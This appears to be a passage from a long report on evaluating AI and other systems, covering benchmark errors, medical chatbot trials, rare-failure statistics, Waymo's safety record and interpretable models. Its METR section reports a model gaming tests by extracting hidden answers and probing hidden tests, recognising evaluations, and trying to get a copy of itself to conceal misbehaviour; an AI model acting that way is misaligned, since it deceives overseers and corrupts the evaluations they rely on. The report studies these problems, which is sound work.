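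Faulty tests usually lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two can partly cancel out and leave a plausible score that isn't a clean measure of either ability or memory. OpenAI uses evaluations like these in deciding whether a model is safe to release, so an error in a programming test can affect release decisions as well as rankings.

### How to score cheating

Even if the tasks are sound, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

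When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
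|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The results differ so much because the time horizon is very sensitive to success rates on long tasks. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If a new scoring rule adds 20 points at every length, the success rate falls to 50% two doublings later, and the time horizon is four times as long. The effect is even larger if the rule mainly adds successes on long tasks, because the success rate then falls more slowly as tasks get longer. METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is extrapolated far beyond the tasks it tested. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

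METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The right way to count cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, and arguably as something worse, because a program that passes its tests without doing its job may go into use. Someone who wants to know what the model can do has a harder problem, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The figure of over 270 hours mostly measures how good the model is at getting work marked as correct.

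METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Exam scores and real users

A model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of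 three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants then read a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People with a model chose the best response no more than 44.2% of the time, which was not clearly different from the control group.

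The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct.

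The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing predicted these results. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

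The trial took place in autumn 2024, and its models are now well out of date. Newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so the trial's percentages shouldn't be used to judge them. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or pay more attention to the answer. But neither limitation makes exam scores a better substitute for testing with users. Multiple-choice questions that already contain all the symptoms can't show whether a new model is better at asking about missing ones.

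Trials like this can also be fairly quick. The researchers collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Staff time would cost far more, but a developer could still run such a trial before releasing a model. Showing whether people's health improved would require a longer trial with real patients.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. A language model might do so because a scenario is unusually tidy or resembles published benchmarks. This does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but if it behaves better during tests, the results will overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

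Suppose that a model breaks its rules in 10% of tasks when it takes them to be real, but in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Running ten times as many tests would make the 2.8% estimate more precise, but the rate in real use would still be 10%. If a later version detected every test, the measured rate would fall to 1%, and its developer might wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

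METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR did not report how often this happened or whether it changed the model's behaviour. The model still cheated frequently, so any such awareness did not make it behave well throughout. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

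Testers can look in the chain of thought for signs that the model recognised the test, and compare the runs that contain them with the runs that don't. This is weak evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the tests it doesn't recognise may differ in other ways. For some uses, it is better to run the model on real cases without acting on its output, as hospitals can do with a sepsis model. A hospital could likewise have a language model summarise current patients' records, and the input would contain nothing artificial for the model to notice.

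That doesn't work as well for a model that sends messages or moves money, because developers have to block its actions or simulate their results, and the model may detect this. So developers have to rely partly on monitoring the model in real use. OpenAI found incidents by monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR argues that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether a model has simply learned to evade the monitoring, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

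## How much testing a rare, severe failure requires

A model can pass a test because the test was too short. If a model makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 cases, 99% of tests with 1,000 cases will contain no failure. After a test with no failures, people who rely on the model need to know how high its failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible failure rate, testers look for the p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

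(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A bound of 1% means that if the true rate were above 1%, 300 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need 58% more trials to support the same claim.

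| System | Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-control software | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| Self-driving cars | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (the US rate in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| A language model | 1 per million queries | 3 million queries |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot demonstrate that flight software has a failure rate as low as one per billion ten-hour missions. Even if 10,000 copies ran at once, software that just met that target would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

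Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways of claiming high reliability with less testing. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

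The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together only about once in 3 billion hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't rule out such shared failures either. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

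Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing it reliably would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

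Language models are quicker to test because developers can run millions of queries in parallel. But even 3 million tests without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of one per million queries. At that rate, a service that handled a billion queries a day would have about 1,000 failures a day.

Mathematical proof can reduce the testing needed, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains. If engineers prove that a program cannot fail on 99.9% of the inputs it receives, they can show an overall failure rate below one in a billion by showing a rate below one in a million on the rest. That takes 3 million tests instead of 3 billion. Engineers generally can't produce such proofs for large neural networks.

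### What counts as a trial

The rule of three bounds the failure rate in real use only if testers draw the trials from real use. With any distribution shift, the bound applies to the test distribution rather than to real use. Attackers are a particular problem because they look for inputs that make the model fail.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a team writes 3,000 prompts and rewords each one 1,000 times. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the team has 3,000 independent trials rather than 3 million, and its bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000.

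Finally, testers must recognise failures. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the grader also wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to review them all before calling the record clean. A clean record is also weak evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

### What an update does to the evidence

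In an email quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Derek Jones, 2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Strictly speaking, every update therefore resets the count of failure-free trials to zero.

The driverless taxi company Waymo has reported that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If a fleet of that size received new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record could rule out only fatality rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

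Discarding all the evidence from before an update is usually too strict, because the update may leave most behaviour unchanged. But counting that evidence in full assumes that the update made nothing worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, and the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The earlier evidence is therefore a rough guide to a new model's common failures. It is much weaker evidence about a rare failure, because a test of ordinary size could miss a tenfold increase in its rate after an update.

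### Replacing trials with other evidence

Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion where failure-free driving is the only evidence. Developers usually have other evidence, but using it requires further assumptions.

#### Minor failures

Developers can count frequent minor failures and infer the rate of severe ones. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, so developers might expect a fleet that causes half as many injuries to cause half as many deaths. This assumes the ratio is the same for software as for people. A fault that made a car ignore one unusual kind of obstacle could kill someone without causing any minor crashes first.

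#### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what people already had reason to believe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one with a harm rate of p and the other with half that rate. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

Suppose a tester considers two possible failure rates equally likely, then runs a benchmark of 520 prompts and sees no failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, and if they are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, it stays very close to 50%. So a tester who ends up confident that a very rare harm is under control was already confident before the test, and needs a separate justification for that earlier confidence.

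Kaur shows that a more discriminating test can require fewer trials. Suppose a skilled attacker succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, if dangerous models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. The attacker's success rates here are invented, so to use the method, testers would need to measure the real rates on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

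#### Simulation

Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the new model's release. Across their GPT-5-series forecasts, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

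Like any sampling method, this one can miss rare failures. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

Developers of self-driving cars can simulate rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence if the simulator is realistic, but a collection of human crashes can't include the ones that only software would cause.

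#### Extrapolation from sampled outputs

A language model can give a safe answer to a query and still have a small chance of giving a dangerous one next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that chance, called the elicitation probability, to forecast failures that have not yet happened. Testers estimate this probability for each query in a sample, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set. The method assumes that −ln(p), where p is the worst query's elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

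Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to chances of about one in 460 and one in 60.

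In one set of misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues predicted the risk in 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is precise enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to certify that a model meets a strict limit. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful instructions. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so it could miss a failure that depended on a kind of query not in the sample.

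*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to produce each answer. This works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original.

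### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's record is the best example so far of evidence from use. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

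| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rates | Clearly better than humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | Yes |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | Yes |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | Yes |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | 9 | 13 | No |
| Secondary crash with an airbag deployed | 19 | 30 | No |
| Death | Not published separately | Not published | No |

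The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. With 3 serious crashes against an expected 58, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. However, Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks it "unknown" until then, so the count may miss some serious crashes. Five more would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 86%, which is still large.

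The record also shows why minor crashes are an imperfect guide to severe ones. Injury crashes fell by 82%, but serious ones fell by 95%. The mix of crashes changed too, since injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and front-to-rear ones by only 48%. The cars looked less safe judged by minor crashes than by serious ones, but the opposite could easily be true of another system.

According to a copy of a Verge report (2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023. This difference matters little for statistical precision, which depends on Waymo's own miles and crashes, but more for how widely the results apply. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also excludes freeways from the comparison,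 and its current cities get little snow.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because injuries to pedestrians and cyclists also fell sharply, and the cars' airbags deploy even when the cars are empty. The comparison includes drunk and distracted human drivers, so the results show an improvement on current driving rather than on careful driving. Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the gap. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

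Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the cars' death rate were 80% below the 2013 national rate, they would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about another year and a half. The result would describe the average of all the software versions that had driven those miles, rather than the version in use by then.

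## Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Testing can take millions of trials to rule out a rare failure, but someone who can read a model may spot a dangerous rule before it harms anyone. If the readable model isn't accurate enough to use, people have to rely on post hoc explanations instead.

### Models that people can read

A rule list is a chain of if–then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

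1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

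If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other list made from the same conditions does better on this formula. For these data, the proof took less than a minute.

A point score adds or subtracts whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The score has two other items. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. Doctors have developed hundreds of scores like this.

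Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the risk, p, and g usually converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The starting point is b, and each fᵢ is a curve showing how much one input adds or subtracts. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Other additive models allow curves that level off or jump, and a reader can look at each one on its own graph. Some also include terms for pairs of inputs, which can be shown on a heat map.

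*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presented a model of this kind that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia and lets a doctor see exactly which inputs raised it. The average risk was about 10%, or −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other terms cancel out, the total is about −0.85 and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

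### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which learned readable rules from the project's data, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

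Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but the patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The rule that asthma meant lower risk was therefore accurate for patients treated this way, but it would be wrong for patients with asthma whom a hospital sent home.

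Held-out data could not expose this problem, because the patients with asthma in the test set had received the same intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* likewise states that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to justify confidence in the neural network.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma entry, but they did not know what other patterns might need removing. If pregnant women also received extra treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where changing one weight fixed the asthma problem.

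Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also tried their method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
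| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs also learned the asthma pattern. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve, but cannot tell from the data how high the new asthma curve should be and must rely on medical judgement. The repair may well lower the model's score on held-out patients.

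The graphs also revealed a quirk in how heart rates were recorded. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset contained no values in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the value for 91% of patients.

A readable curve can also lead people to find explanations for noise. The risk of death rose slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first rise might be due to retirement and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they acknowledge the second could be an artefact.

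### Rudin's argument

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.
2. A readable model can often match the accuracy of a black box.
3. So for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not use a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

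#### Explanations must differ from the model

An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in one case in ten, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so race could help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

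This premise shows that a simple explanation can't be complete, but a partial statement about a model can still be exactly true. A bank could tell an applicant that she would have qualified for a loan with $1,000 less debt, and confirm it by rerunning the model with that change. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine the model's output with information the model lacks, such as unusually serious circumstances of the crime in a criminal case. Although the bank's statement is still true, this is a good reason to prefer a readable model.

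#### What the conclusion requires

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests, because it would allow a black box wherever no readable model performed as well. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would at least force them to try one.

Simple models that use few inputs leave less room for data-entry mistakes, an advantage that accuracy scores can miss. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one incorrectly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With three inputs, the figure is about 3%.

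Rudin reports that the short rule list from Broward County has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that readable models can match the best opaque ones, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning method, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

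### How much accuracy readable models lose

#### Tables

Rudin expects readable models to lose little accuracy on tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds that additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones, while neural networks generally do best when data is plentiful.

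The largest comparisons rank models by how often they beat each other. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept only 51 as suitable for their benchmark. They use Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. *TabAbax* (2026) gives these ratings on another collection of datasets, called Beyond Arena:

| Model | 98 classification datasets | 44 regression datasets |
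|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (a pre-trained model) | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Linear models, tuned and combined | 949 | 793 |

On the classification datasets, these ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat the boosted trees about 80% of the time and the boosted trees would beat the linear models 78% of the time. Developers train models like Kumo-Tabular in advance, so users can apply them to a new table without tuning. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report for a similar model, ranks one version of that model first on all five TabArena leaderboards it presents. These models are opaque, so the most accurate methods for tables have become harder to read since Rudin wrote.

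Ratings don't measure how much a model wins by. A model that won every time by 0.001 would be rated highest, but few hospitals would give up readability for such a small gain. *XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the gap can vary between datasets. On one, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.70 and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, had 0.72. On another, the scores were 0.36 and 0.97. But a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from using a linear model rather than a readable one.

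Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a modern version of Caruana and colleagues' additive models, provide a fairer test of Rudin's second premise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs among the best for predicting quantities. The results against opaque models are mixed:

- In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost on average across a collection of regression datasets. It had help from an opaque model, which the researchers used to choose its four pair terms.
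- In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a new readable model called CALM matched or beat XGBoost on 3 regression datasets and lost on 11. An EBM with pair terms beat CALM on 8 of those 14, so the losses exaggerate the gap between XGBoost and the best readable models.
- Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a compact readable method on 40 datasets. Its average AUROC was within 0.014 of tuned boosted trees, which had roughly 14 to 28 times as many components. EBMs scored slightly higher than the compact method but were much larger. Krishnamoorthy designed the compact method, and 16 of the datasets were artificial ones that tested the ability it was meant to improve.

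A difference of 0.014 is small but not negligible. In a hospital with 40 sick patients and 960 healthy ones, it means ranking about 540 more of the 38,400 sick-healthy pairs incorrectly.

The readable models that come closest to boosted trees are often large, whereas the examples that make readability attractive have three rules or five items. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital returns had 4,456 terms, far more than any doctor would read. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each one changes a given patient's risk, because usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. This explains each prediction faithfully, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could go unread for years.

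The benchmarks also miss some of the benefits of reading a model, because they use fixed datasets that nobody corrects after seeing what a model has learned. In Rudin's project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved performance by much more than that. Erickson and colleagues also left out data with distribution shift, so their ratings don't measure how well models keep working at a new hospital.

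#### Images and text

The second premise is weakest for images and text, where a single input variable means very little on its own. A point score that weighted each pixel would be neither accurate nor informative.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and classifies the new picture by their total similarity. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, so a reader can see which two heads it matched without knowing what made them similar. If it matched two X-rays because both had a scanner artefact in the same place, the display might show the location but not that the artefact caused the match.

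Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse Rudin's position but acknowledge that simple scores and rules may lack accuracy on complex data. They want developers to build more interpretable methods for images and genetic data. Rudin's proposed rule would still allow opaque methods for these data until interpretable ones perform as well.

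Whether a readable model can handle text depends on the task. The New York team turned free-text repair tickets into inputs for readable models, and a hospital could similarly search letters for words that predict a missed appointment. But no rule list or additive model can summarise a patient's history or answer an open question. If language models were banned from these tasks, people would have to do the work or it would not be done.

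### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk is flat up to age 50 and then rises. For a 45-year-old, the explanation would show no effect of age if LIME varied her age by three years either way, but would show that age raises the risk if it varied her age by 30 years. Both explanations would correctly describe different parts of the curve, but a doctor who saw only one could easily misread it.

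Shapley values come from a method for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose a model's baseline risk is 10%. Feature A alone raises it to 20%, feature B alone raises it to 14%, and both together raise it to 30%. The two features add 20 percentage points between them, and the credit that each one gets depends on which comes first:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
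| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| B, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, so A gets 13 points and B gets 7. Alone, A adds 10 points and B adds 4. The other 6 points appear only when both features are present, and the method splits them equally.

SHAP, the most popular software for this, needs a rule for what leaving a feature out means. It usually replaces the feature's value with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions, so the credit each feature gets depends on which patients are used. With 46 inputs there are about 70 trillion combinations of features to include or leave out, so for most models SHAP has to approximate the credits.

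Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that many people consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. They recommend it for showing which inputs drove one patient's predicted risk, but warn that the credit it assigns to each input describes association rather than cause and can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary.

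### What the explanations fail to tell

Removing A from a patient with both features lowers the model's output from 30% to 14%. This is a drop of 16 points, although a doctor who sees that A gets 13 points might expect a drop of 13. Removing B instead lowers the output by 10 points, although B gets 7. Two explanation methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because one divides credit among the features and the other measures the effect of a change.

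Even a feature with a Shapley value of zero can affect a model's prediction. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, feature A alone raises it to 15%, feature B alone raises it to 20%, and the two together give 15%. A adds 5 percentage points when it is included before B and subtracts 5 when it is included after B, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. But removing A from a patient with both features would raise her predicted risk from 15% to 20%.

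Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if each feature gets the credit it would get on its own when the features don't interact. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is common for neural networks.

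A model with one input shows why completeness causes problems. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives one applicant a 60% chance of approval and the average applicant a 50% chance. A complete method must attribute the whole 10-point difference to her income. It gives income the same +10 points whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her chance of approval.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses the credits to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For any way of making that decision, there are models on which

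specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, the credits are no more helpful than a coin toss. The theorem applies to model types that are flexible enough, including most neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the credits reflect the model correctly.

Worst cases can be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, then tested whether the explanations could show in which direction an input moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and two methods based on the slope of the model's output did better on simple tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, whereas people usually look at whole regions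 of a heat map.

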